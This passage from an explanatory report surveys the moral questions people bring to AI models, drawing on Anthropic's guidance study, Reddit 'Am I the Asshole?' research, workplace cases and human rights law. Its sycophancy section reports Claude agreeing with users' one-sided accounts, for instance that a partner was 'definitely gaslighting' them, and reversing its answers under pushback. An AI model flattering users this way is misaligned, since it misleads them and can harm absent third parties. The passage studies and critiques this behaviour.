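The researchers also had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose an option in each dilemma. They scored each of the four broad values by averaging the rates at which a model preferred it to each of the others. Growth scored 12.5 to 19.9 percentage points higher than connection, depending on the model. On the careers forum, growth scored 13 to 18 points higher than security, so these models might well have advised our user to build violins.

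But this is weak evidence that the advice people get now is biased. The companies have released newer models, and the three in the study had to pick an option without explaining it or asking questions. Chen and colleagues also did not compare the models' choices with what people would have chosen. People who ask a careers forum whether to leave a job may often have good reasons to leave.

### Dealing with authorities

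Questions about visas or benefits claims concern the user's own life, but they also involve dealing with the state. Anthropic gives immigration pathways as an example of a high-stakes question. Researchers tend to classify such questions as legal. The classifier in *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of ways to alert chatbot users to risks, puts immigration, courts and legal procedures under legal advice. Its definition of legal advice doesn't mention benefits, so a question about housing benefit could count as either legal or financial advice. This makes it hard to count questions about dealing with authorities as a group.

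Users in this position usually seem to want to know which form to use, what evidence to send, or how to appeal. The studies don't measure how often they ask what is right, but such questions are probably rare, because these users cannot change the rules and could lose their home or their right to stay in the country if they make a mistake.

The moral question tends to come up within a practical one. A benefits claimant asks whether she has to declare the £40 a week her brother gives her for food. A man applying for a visitor visa asks how to describe the purpose of his trip and mentions that he hopes to find work. Both may owe the authorities the truth, and the assistant has to decide whether to say so or only explain the form. If the claimant thinks the rule about gifts is cruel, she may also wonder how much honesty she owes the office that applies it, which makes her question partly a public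 one.

The office also has duties to her, such as deciding her claim lawfully and hearing her side. These questions involve the user's dealings with the state more directly than any others about one's own life, and the state is the main duty-bearer in human rights treaties.

### High stakes and no professional to ask

Anthropic also had Claude rate the stakes of each guidance conversation. ThePrint reports that Claude rated the stakes as high or extremely high in 94% of legal questions, 82% of parenting questions, 81% of health questions and 80% of money questions. The health figure seems high if many of those questions were about sleep and calories, so Claude may have overrated the stakes.

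Anthropic says that in high-stakes settings Claude "appropriately acknowledges its limits" and recommends human guidance. But ThePrint reports from the same research that Claude acknowledged its limits in 47% of guidance conversations overall and in 72% of those with very high stakes. Anthropic also cites a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that people are very likely to adopt AI guidance whether the stakes are low or high.

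Some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic's post doesn't give a number, and a count would miss users in the same position who didn't mention it. In 22% of guidance conversations, users mentioned having sought support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. In the other 78%, users may or may not have had anyone else to ask.

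Advising a tenant who faces eviction to see a lawyer doesn't help her if she can't pay for one. But if an assistant confidently gives her the wrong deadline, she could lose her flat, and she would have no lawyer to catch the mistake. An assistant can reduce both risks by explaining the rule, telling her which facts would change the answer and pointing her to free legal advice. Anthropic plans to create evaluations for high-stakes domains, particularly with people who have no other source of help in mind. To set a pass mark, the company will have to decide how much risk of error is acceptable when the alternative is no advice.

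## Questions about partners, family and friends

Anthropic's 2026 guidance study puts most questions about people close to the user under two labels, relationships and parenting. Parenting was not among the four largest domains, so it made up at most 11% of guidance conversations. Both labels are coarse. For example, the relationships label covers both whether to confess an affair and how to talk to a crush. For finer detail, researchers have used a public forum where people describe their quarrels at length and ask strangers who was in the wrong.

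### The "Am I the Asshole?" forum

On "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum, users describe a conflict they were in and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters can choose from five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, everyone is at fault, nobody is at fault, or the post doesn't contain enough information. After 18 hours, a program gives the post the verdict of the highest-scoring comment.

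Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) sorted about 103,000 of these threads by subject in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*. They used an algorithm that found 70 clusters of words that tend to occur in the same posts, and estimated how strongly each post belonged to each cluster. Three of the researchers independently named each cluster, and merging those with the same name left 47 topics, which covered about 94% of the posts. The two most common topics were communication and relationships.

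The researchers sorted the topics into five groups: identities (people and their ties to others), aspects (the way something is done, such as manners), processes (ongoing matters, such as a couple's sex life), events (one-off occasions) and things (everything else). The most common topics were all identities or aspects. People often asked about how they had said or done something, as well as whether they should have done it.

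Most dilemmas combined at least two topics, such as family and money. Nguyen and colleagues showed posts to 285 online workers, who chose an average of 1.7 topics per post. For posts that were new to the algorithm, its first choice of topic matched 59% of the workers' answers, and its first two choices together matched 82%. Anthropic's rule allows only one label, so a question about lending money to a brother might count only as finance.

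The topic of a quarrel doesn't show what anyone owed. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) classified 369,161 posts by the kind of wrong the poster might have committed. Three of the researchers read about 500 posts and then listed 29 types of wrong. Next, 1,227 participants labeled 5,090 posts, and the researchers trained a language model on those labels to label the rest.

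At least two participants chose the same type for 88% of the posts. Much of this overlap could be due to chance, because participants ticked almost three types per post. If three people each ticked three of the 29 types at random, at least two of them would share a type about 65% of the time.

The table gives six of the types. The last column shows the average share of votes against the poster, counting only posts in which the poster was the one who had acted.

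| Type | What the poster may have done | Share of posts | Votes against the poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational transgression | Done something the other person disapproves of | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Overreaction | Responded too strongly to someone's behaviour or situation | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Relational omission | Not done something the other person wants or expects | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 22.9% | 34.7% |
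| Private emotion | Felt something inappropriate that nobody else knows about | 12.7% | 28.1% |
| Judgmentalness | Passed judgement on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |

A post counts as a relational transgression, the type in the first row, if someone in a relationship with the poster disapproves of what the poster did. A man whose sister hates his new tattoo would qualify, although he has no obligation to her about it. The 44% of posts in this row therefore did not necessarily concern a broken obligation to someone close. The relationships also include those with managers and doctors, though both relational types were more common in closer relationships. Because a post could have several types, the shares in the table cannot be added together.

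Yudkin and colleagues also asked 510 people, chosen to match the US population, to describe something that had made them worry they were in the wrong. Unintended harm was the most common type in this group, but three of the top four types concerned what people in a relationship expect of each other. These expectations are therefore prominent outside Reddit too, though this may not be true outside the United States. The researchers suspect that relational obligations would be even more prominent in collectivist societies, but they did not test this.

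### What people think they owe each other

Disputes about honesty are often about who is entitled to know something. In one thread that Nguyen and colleagues reproduce, a woman has married a black man without telling her family, whom she describes as racist. Her husband expects her to tell them, and she asks whether she would be wrong to keep quiet on her visits home. She may owe it to him to acknowledge the marriage, regardless of what she owes her relatives. The winning comment said she would be wrong. Another commenter blamed only the family and thought the couple could decide together to avoid the row. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that such splits are common, citing an earlier collection of 32,000 dilemmas from the forum.

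Forum users judge lying more harshly than concealing something. 43% of votes went against posters who may have lied, compared with 35% against those who may have concealed something. People also worry about having been too honest, and telling a potentially hurtful truth came up in 14% of posts.

Partners who agree to be exclusive owe each other fidelity, but many couples never settle what that rules out. A man who texts his ex every night without telling his girlfriend might ask an assistant whether he is cheating. The answer depends on what the two of them understood to be off limits, and his hiding the messages suggests he knew she would object. The forum data don't help much here. "Cheating" drew the most condemnation of all 29 types, at 45%, but Yudkin and colleagues include any cheating where people cooperate or trust each other, which could include cheating at cards.

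A broken promise came up in 9% of posts. People usually agree that a promise was made but disagree about what excuses breaking it and what the person owes afterwards. Someone who agreed to be a bridesmaid and then lost her job has a good excuse for not paying for the dress and the flight. She still owes the bride an early warning, and her excuse is much weaker if she waits until the week before the wedding.

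Questions about sharing burdens concern rent, housework, and who gets up with the baby. Each person ought to do their fair share, but there are several reasonable ways to work out what that is. A couple could split the rent equally, by income, or by how much space each person uses, and each partner may sincerely favour the rule that costs them less. Housework is harder because people also disagree about how much of it needs doing. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a collection of everyday social norms, lists a forum post about simply not wanting to do household chores.

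Grown children ask what they owe ageing parents. A woman with two young children and a full-time job might ask whether she can move her father into a care home after promising him she never would. She probably has to make sure that someone looks after him properly. Whether she has to do it herself is much less clear, and may depend on what her brother is doing. On the forum, people who posted about their mothers were more likely than those who posted about boyfriends to worry about failing to do what someone expected, and less likely to worry about expecting something of the other person.

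Parenting questions differ from the others because the child did not choose the relationship and cannot negotiate its terms or leave. Parents owe their children care but also have authority over them, so they have to ask how much they must give up for a child and how far they may overrule one. A mother who finds messages from an older man on her 14-year-old's phone has to weigh her daughter's safety against her privacy, which the main treaty on children's rights also protects. Most people would say that safety matters more here, but they would be less sure if the mother had seen no sign of danger and simply wanted to look through the phone.

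Anthropic lists questions about infant care among the high-stakes questions it found. Parents who ask how to get a baby to sleep, for example, seem to want facts, but they also have to choose between the child's comfort and their own rest. If the parents disagree, the assistant is advising one of them about a decision that belongs to both.

A person who wrongs a friend owes the friend an acknowledgement and usually some attempt to put things right, but the friend doesn't clearly owe forgiveness in return. If a man's brother stole from him, apologized, repaid the money and now wants to come for Christmas, the man can accept that the debt is settled and still not want him in the house. An assistant would be treating forgiveness as a duty if it urged him to reconcile because families matter, but telling him to cut his brother off would give the apology and repayment no weight.

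Few people think that anyone without dependants has a duty to stay with a partner they no longer love. Their obligations mostly concern how and when to leave: telling the partner plainly, not letting them sign a two-year lease first, and dividing the savings fairly. Illness makes this harder. Another post in *Social Chemistry 101* is about not wanting to spend time with a sick girlfriend, and a person who wants to leave a partner during chemotherapy may reasonably wonder whether they have to wait. There are even fewer rules for ending a friendship, and people rarely announce that one is over, so a user may not know whether they owe an old friend an explanation for drifting away.

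### Obligations that come from a tie

Philosophers use the term "special obligations" for duties that people have because of a particular relationship, such as sitting with a father in hospital or remembering a friend's birthday. Other duties, such as not pushing strangers down the stairs, apply to everyone.

Philosophers disagree about what creates obligations to family and friends. The view that people take on obligations only by choice easily explains what spouses and friends owe each other, but it has trouble explaining what children owe their parents. Consider a woman whose father left when she was two and who now asks her for help with his rent. If being his daughter is enough to create an obligation, she owes him something. If the obligation must come from the care he gave her or from a relationship they actually have, she may owe him no more than she owes any stranger in need. An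 assistant takes a side in this dispute if it tells her "he's still your father" or that she owes him nothing.

These obligations are also matters of degree. A son who never visits his mother is neglecting her, and one who visits every day is not, but no particular number of visits separates the two. His work, the distance and her health all affect how much is enough. When a son asks an assistant whether he is a bad son, telling him what more he could reasonably do would usually be more accurate than a plain yes or no.

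Often nobody can demand that the obligation be met. If a woman doesn't visit her best friend after the friend's operation, the friend may be hurt, perhaps rightly, but she can't insist on a visit as she could insist on getting back a loan. A visit made under pressure would also be worth less to her. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately count such cases as dilemmas, although stricter definitions require a conflict between two duties. They draw on the philosopher Julia Driver, who wrote about choices in which neither option is morally required but one would earn praise and the other blame.

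Some obligations between close people are different. A small child can't waive the need for food, and others can provide it if the parents don't. A friend who lent £500 can ask for it back.

The forum verdicts fit the idea that many of these expectations are not enforceable. Relational omissions drew the smallest share of votes against the poster of any type, 24% compared with an average of 31%. Yudkin and colleagues infer that people may worry more than they need to about saying no to those close to them. This is plausible, but the voters are strangers who lose nothing when a poster skips a sister's birthday and who know her expectations only from the poster's description. They may give those expectations too little weight. The people who ask may also be unusually conscientious, in which case the low figure is weak evidence about people who let their families down and never wonder about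 it.

### Asking in public and in private

People who post on the forum have chosen to be judged by strangers, whereas someone who asks an assistant whether she was too hard on her son may never want another person to read the question. People are probably too ashamed to post about some of the most serious matters, and probably post about others because they enjoy drama. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the posters are not a representative sample even of Reddit users, who tend to be young (44% are between 18 and 29).

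The forum's moderators also do not allow posts about violence, revenge or reproductive autonomy, so a woman could not ask there whether to leave a husband who hits her or whether to tell her boyfriend about a pregnancy. Nguyen and colleagues excluded posts with fewer than ten comments, and Yudkin and colleagues excluded those with fewer than five, which probably removed many dull but typical questions.

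People also use forums and assistants to ask different kinds of questions. Forum users mostly ask for a verdict on something they have already done, although they can also ask whether a planned action would be wrong. Users of an assistant can ask for a plan or a draft and discuss it over several messages before acting. The forum studies are good evidence of the kinds of obligation that trouble people, but as with the career dilemmas from Reddit, their percentages do not apply to assistants. The survey of 510 Americans removes some of the distortion from Reddit, but it asked people what had worried them, which may differ from what they would ask an AI.

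### Judging someone who isn't there

A user writes that her husband never helps with the baby and asks whether he is selfish. The assistant doesn't know whether he works nights, whether she has told him he does everything wrong, or whether he spends his evenings playing video games. Her account may be honest and still leave out the facts he would think most important.

The forum has the same difficulty. The verdict was that the poster was not at fault in 65% of posts in 2018 and 55% in 2019. Most posters may have been in the right, or they may have told the story in their own favor, and nobody can tell which from the threads. But the forum has some safeguards that a private chat lacks. Commenters can question the poster publicly and ask for more information, and readers who disagree can see each other's reasons. Nguyen and colleagues found that the moral considerations in the winning comments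 often differed from those in the posts, so commenters were not simply adopting the poster's framing.

In the guidance study, Anthropic found that when Claude went wrong, it had often adopted the user's view of the situation. In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was at fault, even though it had only the user's account. Anthropic gives the example of an assistant agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, that is, manipulating them into doubting their own memory or judgement. In another, Claude helped users find romantic interest in ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

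When a user asks an assistant about her husband, the answer can affect him too. If she leaves him partly because the assistant agreed that he was selfish, he has lost his marriage without a chance to respond to that accusation. The user also has an interest in accuracy, since a confident but wrong judgment of her husband won't help her much.

An assistant can often give a useful answer without deciding who is right. If a woman says her partner leaves all the night feeds to her, the assistant can tell her that he is not doing his share unless he has a good reason, and ask whether he has one. It can also help her raise the matter with him. This is better than declining to judge, because what she describes is unfair if her account is complete.

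Insisting on balance can also do harm. A user who writes that her boyfriend takes her wages and checks her phone should not first have to consider his point of view. He might dispute the facts, but if they are true, few explanations would excuse him, and waiting for his side could put her in danger. An assistant has the most reason to withhold judgment when a missing fact could easily reverse it, as with the night feeds.

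### Sycophancy

AI researchers use the term sycophancy for an assistant agreeing with or praising users more than is warranted. Anthropic measured it with a classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the user wanted to hear.

Claude behaved sycophantically in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations were much more common than spiritual ones, so they contained the most sycophantic replies. They made up only 12% of guidance conversations, but these figures imply that they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

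Anthropic thinks Claude is more sycophantic about relationships because users push back more often in those conversations, and Claude is more likely to be sycophantic when they do. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and in 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic thinks pushback has this effect because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic, and because it has only the user's side of the story.

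These figures support the explanation only weakly. If pushback raises the rate by nine percentage points in every domain, then six extra points of pushback would raise the rate for relationships by only about half a point, leaving nearly all of the gap between 25% and 9% unexplained. Pushback may raise the rate more in conversations about relationships than elsewhere, but Anthropic gives no separate figure for this. Otherwise, most of the gap must come from something else, such as how often users present a one-sided story without needing to argue for it.

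Some of the link with pushback may also come from how sycophancy was measured. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can only fail that check if someone challenges it. Changing position is also not always sycophantic, because a user who objects may supply a fact that changes the answer.

The classifier also has only the user's account to work from. It can detect that Claude sounded too sure of the husband's guilt, but not whether he was guilty. The 25% therefore measures how Claude handled the conversation, not how often it wrongly blamed someone. Some of the sycophantic replies will have been correct by luck, and some of the careful ones will have been too generous to people who were behaving badly.

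### Later models

Anthropic used these findings to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, its newest models when it published the study in April 2026. It identified ways users had pushed Claude into sycophancy, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and created fictional relationship scenarios that used them. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution.

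To test the result, Anthropic took real guidance conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new models part of each conversation as if they had written the earlier replies. This makes the test hard because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Both new models also improved in guidance generally.

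In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer when the user objected. The newer Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A model can use a user's earlier statements to correct a question in this way even without the other person's view.

The test behind the halving measured how well a model recovers in conversations that had already gone wrong, all from users who had chosen to send feedback. The result does not mean that the rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to about 12%. If Anthropic picked some of the test conversations because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, they would have been unusually hard for that model, and a new model with the same general tendency could have scored better on them by chance.

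Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, since many other things change between one model and the next. To isolate the data's effect, it would have had to train a similar model without the relationship scenarios. Its graders were Claude models, which may miscategorise conversations, although staff checked a small subset by hand.

The test also did not measure whether the new models' advice was better for the people involved. Anthropic proposes to find out more by interviewing users after they receive guidance. The interviews could show whether a user left her husband or spoke to him first, but researchers would have only her account of how it went unless they also spoke to him.

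## Questions about work and professional duty

A user who complains about a manager gives an assistant one side of the story, just as a user who complains about a husband does. But work adds obligations that family life mostly lacks. Employees have agreed to a contract and usually take orders from someone, and many have duties to patients, clients or customers.

Anthropic's count of career guidance is a poor measure of how often these obligations come up, because it includes purely practical questions about which job to take and leaves out requests to draft something, such as a layoff notice.

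### Conflicts with a boss or colleague

An analyst spends three months building a sales forecast. A colleague tells her that their manager has presented it to the directors without mentioning her, and she asks an AI assistant whether to say something.

Whether the manager wronged her depends on what he told the directors. In many offices, managers routinely present their team's work and everyone in the room knows it, so leaving out her name may not have harmed her. But if he said he had built the forecast himself, he lied to the directors and took credit that could have counted towards her promotion. She wasn't at the meeting, so she may not know what he said, and the assistant doesn't know.

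She could wrong people too. If she complains to the directors and the manager did credit her in the written report, she will have damaged his reputation over a misunderstanding. If a junior colleague cleaned the data for her, an email that calls the forecast "my work" would deny him credit, which is what she thinks the manager did to her. An assistant drafting that email could usefully ask whether anyone else contributed.

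Loyalty and candour both seem to favour the analyst speaking to her manager privately before going over his head, since that lets him correct the record himself. That case is weaker if he has misstated things before, and weaker still if he punishes people who object. He also has a say in her pay, so if she keeps quiet, it may be more from prudence than loyalty. She could lose a bonus or her job by following advice to be assertive, a risk the adviser does not share.

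In *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues recorded how Claude responded to the values users expressed. Claude supported them, strongly or mildly, in 42.7% of the subjective conversations. It reframed them in 6.6%, acknowledging the user's concern but suggesting another way of looking at it, and resisted them in 5.4%. Reframing was disproportionately common in discussions of mental health and of dealings with other people, which may include quarrels at work. But the percentages cover topics ranging from fiction to marketing, so they don't show how often Claude took an employee's side against a manager. The conversations also date from February 2025, and 91% of them were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

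### Duties of a role

Some duties come with a job. A nurse has to keep a patient's diagnosis to herself, though a neighbour could mention it without breaking any rule. A lawyer argues for her client even when she thinks the other side deserves to win.

The strength of such a duty depends partly on where it comes from. If the lawyer's duty comes from her agreement to act for the client, it is as strong against a tenant with no lawyer as against a bank with a team of them. If it comes from the idea that trials work better when each side has someone to argue for it, the duty is weaker against the tenant, because the tenant has no one in that role.

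A reference letter can affect people the writer will never meet. A restaurant manager asks an AI assistant to write a warm reference for a cook she dismissed. He was fast and popular, but he twice served customers with allergies without checking the ingredients. He has now applied to run a school kitchen.

If she leaves the incidents out, the school may hire the cook because of her letter, and children with allergies bear most of the risk. A more careful applicant could also lose the job to him. If she makes the incidents sound worse than they were, or omits that he has since taken a food safety course, she wrongs him. The assistant can't take any of this into account if she asks only for a warm reference and doesn't mention the incidents. If she does mention them, the assistant could write a letter that praises the cook's speed and states what happened, or suggest that she decline to write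 one.

British employers generally don't have to provide a reference, but any reference they do provide must be fair and accurate. A glowing letter that hides the incidents is therefore legally risky. A letter that only confirms his dates of employment is probably safe for the manager, but it would leave the school unaware of the allergies. The law mostly leaves her to decide whether she has a moral duty to tell the school more.

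### Where professional codes and employment law stop

Licensed professionals can often look up an answer. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states have adopted in varying forms, cover confidentiality in Rule 1.6. A lawyer "shall not reveal information relating to the representation of a client" unless the client agrees, permission is implied by the work, or one of several listed exceptions applies.

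Suppose a lawyer representing a landlord in a rent dispute learns from his papers that he is close to bankruptcy. A friend of hers is about to lend him money, and she asks an assistant whether she can warn the friend. Unless the landlord is using her services to commit fraud, the confidentiality rule almost certainly forbids it. The assistant could tell her so without weighing friendship against confidentiality from scratch.

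In the same papers, she finds an engineer's report that the boiler is leaking carbon monoxide into occupied flats. The landlord refuses to fix it. Under an exception to Rule 1.6, a lawyer "may reveal" what she reasonably believes necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", so she is allowed to warn the tenants but doesn't have to. If she says nothing and a family dies, she has not broken the rule, though few people would think she had done what she ought to. The model rule leaves the decision to her conscience, but Illinois has made disclosure a duty in such cases.

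Rule 1.6 also binds only lawyers, so it would not apply to the landlord's bookkeeper if he read the same report and asked an assistant the same question. Even asking is risky for the lawyer, because typing in the landlord's name and address may disclose client information to the company that runs the assistant.

Employment law covers many people who have no professional code. Suppose an office worker notices that her employer, a home-care company, bills the council for visits that never took place. British law protects workers who report a suspected crime through the proper channels if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest, but it generally doesn't require them to report. She still has to decide what she owes the council and the clients who waited for a carer, and how much of her family's income she should risk for them. Colleagues who signed false timesheets under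 pressure could also lose their jobs. That is a good reason to mention the pressure in her report, but not a good reason to hide the fraud.

The law gives less help when a practice is distasteful but legal. If the company steered anxious clients towards expensive alarms they didn't need and stayed within consumer law, an employee who complained publicly might have no protection. Human rights treaties add labour rights, but these mostly place duties on states.

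### Moral choices inside ordinary tasks

A manager asks an assistant to write a notice telling twelve warehouse workers that their jobs will end in June. He asks for a positive tone and mentions that the firm has found an agency to do the same work for less.

An assistant drafting a layoff notice has to decide what reason to give. The choice is similar to one that Huang and colleagues note in a draft apology, which can emphasise accountability or reputation management. If the notice announces "an exciting restructuring", the dismissed workers may conclude that the firm no longer needs anyone to do their jobs. They might then not challenge their dismissals, even if they had legal grounds to. The workers who remain could also misjudge their own prospects.

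The manager doesn't owe the twelve workers a full account of the company's plans, some of which he may have to keep confidential, but any reason he gives should be true. The assistant can make the notice kind without inventing a better reason for the dismissals. It can thank the workers, state the final date and pay clearly, and offer references.

A similar problem arises when a seller of wireless earphones asks for marketing copy that promises 30 hours of battery life, a figure from a test at low volume with noise cancelling off. Buyers who expect 30 hours at normal settings could waste their money, and a competitor who publishes a realistic figure could lose sales. Calling the earphones "the best on the market" would mislead fewer people, because most readers don't take that kind of boast literally but can't easily tell when a battery figure is unrealistic.

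An assistant helping with a performance review usually can't tell whether the text is true. A manager who asks for harsher wording may have been too lenient in the first draft, or may want grounds to dismiss someone whose work was acceptable. An inflated review can also harm a colleague competing for the same promotion. The assistant can ask for examples and tie each criticism or compliment to one. This doesn't guarantee fairness, but it gives the employee something specific to dispute.

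Requests like these rarely show up in the data on values, since few marketers would describe their own copy as deceptive. Huang and colleagues found that Claude tended to respond with "honesty" and "ethical integrity" when users expressed "deception" as a value, but this overwhelmingly happened when people were trying to get around the model's safeguards.

### How often people delegate consequential tasks

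*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, a study by Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, provides the best evidence on how much is at stake in these tasks. It covers 249,834 Claude conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. The researchers had Claude assign each task to one of four tiers based on how hard the task would be to undo, who would see the result, and how much damage a mistake could do.

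| Tier | What it covers | Example from the prompt | Share of rated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private work that is easy to undo | Personal notes | 20% |
| Operational | Internal work with moderate stakes | A draft team presentation | 24% |
| Consequential | Work that affects outsiders, is hard to undo, or has a large impact inside an organisation | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% |
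| High stakes | Irreversible work, or work with major public, financial or legal impact | A regulatory filing | 12% |

Anthropic defines consequential tasks more briefly, as work that "affects others or is hard to undo". People delegated such tasks in about 37% of all Claude conversations. Anthropic reports over half, but the top two tiers add up to 56% only of the conversations that contained a task Claude could rate. That excludes the 34% of all conversations that were casual chat, open-ended exploration, or questions with nothing to produce. A separate question about high-stakes tasks supports this calculation, since such tasks appeared in 7.8% of all conversations, which is almost the same as 12% of the two-thirds that Claude could rate.

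The researchers tested these labels only lightly. For each question, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand. Claude's answers were right 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the prompts until Claude got all the sampled conversations right. Because they had used those conversations to improve the prompts, this success is weak evidence that Claude labelled a quarter of a million others correctly. They also checked that the answers were spread across the categories, but random guesses would be too.

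Nor is this a sample of people at work. It includes coursework, health questions and fiction, and Anthropic again left out business accounts.

### Why "consequential" doesn't mean "moral"

Claude considered three things, none of which was what one person owes another. The prompt's examples of high-stakes work include a security patch and a software release that affects thousands of users. Mistakes in such work could be very expensive, but usually everyone involved wants the same result and the difficulty is technical.

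The paper's example of a high-stakes conversation, taken from WildChat, is a request for a letter to stop a trademark registration. At one point, the assistant's draft asks the authorities to halt the registration of the user's own trademark. Sending the letter could cost the user a lot of money, but the error is due to incompetence.

In another sample conversation, a student asks for a 1,000-word speech on the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar for an assessed school presentation. The researchers class this as consequential because other people will see the presentation, the issue is politically sensitive, and the student's marks may depend on it. They don't mention the most direct moral question, which is whether the student may present the speech as their own work.

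The top tiers would also miss many moral questions. Someone who asks "Should I tell my manager that a friend is faking his hours?" isn't requesting a document, so Claude might well decide that there is no task to rate. A performance review stays inside the company and could count as merely operational, even if the employee loses a promotion because of it. When the researchers scored each subject from 0 to 3, legal and financial guidance scored highest, at 2.14, while personal health and lifestyle guidance scored 1.19, below software development at 1.37. That order plausibly reflects how serious mistakes in a piece of work would be, but it would be a strange ranking of where moral questions arise.

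The 56% therefore doesn't measure how many tasks raise moral questions, and the true share could be higher. The data Anthropic released from the study could support a better estimate, since they sort the high-stakes tasks into 61 clusters. A researcher could look for clusters in which the user's interests probably conflict with someone else's, such as any about dismissals. But the Stanford group told Claude to name these clusters by the type of task and leave out its specific content, so a name like "submit a formal complaint" would not show whether the complaint was fair.

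### Who makes the choice

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* reports that the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, which Anthropic describes as people setting the direction. The AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18%. This might suggest that users make most of the moral choices in their tasks themselves.

The definition behind the 72% is too loose to show that. Claude was supposed to choose this category when the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task", and people can supply necessary input without making the important decisions. Claude judged that the AI worked mostly on its own in only 4.9% of conversations about personal medical guidance, but a patient can describe a rash without directing the diagnosis.

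Users also tended to give loose instructions. Their language averaged 2.74 for precision on a scale from 1 to 6. In 41% of conversations, the user asked for the whole result at once, which received the lowest score for breaking work into steps. The manager who asks for a positive layoff notice could easily count as leading the task, even though he has left the assistant to decide how to explain the dismissals.

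People often adapt the replies they get. The share who used a reply unchanged fell from 21% for ephemeral tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones. Adapting the reply was the main way of using it in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks, but this fell to 52% for high-stakes tasks, where 21% mainly asked for explanations. The researchers worry that this shift could weaken human oversight where it matters most, but someone who asks what a clause means before signing a contract may be taking more care.

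## What human rights instruments require, and of whom

Human rights instruments are mostly about the people who hold rights. Many articles begin with "everyone" or "no one", so they read like rules that all of us must follow. A different article of the same text usually specifies who has the duties, and in most treaties that article places them on states.

### The parts of a right

Suppose a husband secretly installs a program on his wife's phone to forward her messages to him. The most relevant right is in Article 17 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with anyone's privacy, family, home or correspondence. Applying this right means working out who holds it, who must honour it, what it requires and what limits it allows.

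The wife clearly holds the right. Under Article 2, each state that has joined the Covenant owes these rights to all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, so she would hold it even if she were a foreigner without a visa. The requirement also seems clear, since secretly reading someone's messages is an obvious interference with their correspondence.

States must honour the right. Article 17 does not name anyone, but in Article 2 "each State Party" undertakes "to respect and to ensure" the rights in the Covenant. That undertaking binds every public body, from the ministry of justice to the town council, but not the husband.

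The UN Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor the Covenant, states in paragraph 8 of *General Comment No. 31* (2004) that the Covenant's obligations bind states. These obligations do not "as such, have direct horizontal effect as a matter of international law", meaning that they do not directly govern dealings between private persons. The Committee adds that the Covenant is not a substitute for a country's own criminal or civil law.

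Under the same paragraph, a state fully meets its duty only if it also protects people against private acts that would impair their rights. It can therefore violate the wife's right by letting her husband spy on her, or by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent, investigate, punish or redress the spying. If the police investigate properly and can't prove who installed the program, the state may have met its duty. The Committee's general comments are influential readings of the treaty, but they do not bind states in the way the treaty does.

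The Committee limits this duty to rights that can sensibly apply between private persons. These include the right to privacy and the ban on torture, which the Committee extends to private people who have others in their power. The right to a trial without undue delay is excluded because private persons do not conduct trials.

The limits on a right also depend on its wording. Article 7 bans torture without exception. Article 19 lets a state restrict free expression by law when necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. The Committee requires any such restriction to be proportionate and to leave the essence of the right intact. In a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, Article 4 lets states suspend some rights, including privacy, but not the bans on torture and slavery. In normal times, the right to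 privacy bars only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference, so police who read a suspect's messages under a court order in a murder inquiry probably don't violate it.

These tests are for judging what governments do, and they fit private life badly. A woman who won't let her husband hold prayer meetings in their living room is restricting how he practises his religion, but it would make little sense to ask whether the restriction is provided for by law.

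### Respect, protect and fulfil

Lawyers usually divide a state's obligations into duties to respect, protect and fulfil a right. The philosopher Henry Shue proposed a forerunner of this scheme in *Basic Rights* (1980), where he argued that every basic right involves duties to avoid depriving people of what it covers, to protect them from deprivation by others, and to help those who have been deprived. He was arguing against the idea that some rights, such as freedom from torture, only require governments to hold back, while others, such as the right to food, require them to spend money. The Norwegian lawyer Asbjørn Eide gave the duties their present names in a 1987 report to the United Nations on the right to food.

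The wife's right to privacy involves all three. To respect it, the state must not read her messages itself without a lawful and sufficient reason. This applies to the police, the intelligence service and a public hospital that employs her.

Article 17 gives everyone the right to "the protection of the law" against interference, so the state must protect her from people like her husband. It needs a law that makes what he did unlawful, and officials who enforce that law. If a police officer tells her that the couple should settle the matter themselves, the state may be in breach of the Covenant.

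To fulfil the right, the state has to make it usable. She needs a court she can afford and officers who know how to examine a phone. The Committee also expects states to educate the public about the Covenant, and a campaign about spyware would be one way to do this.

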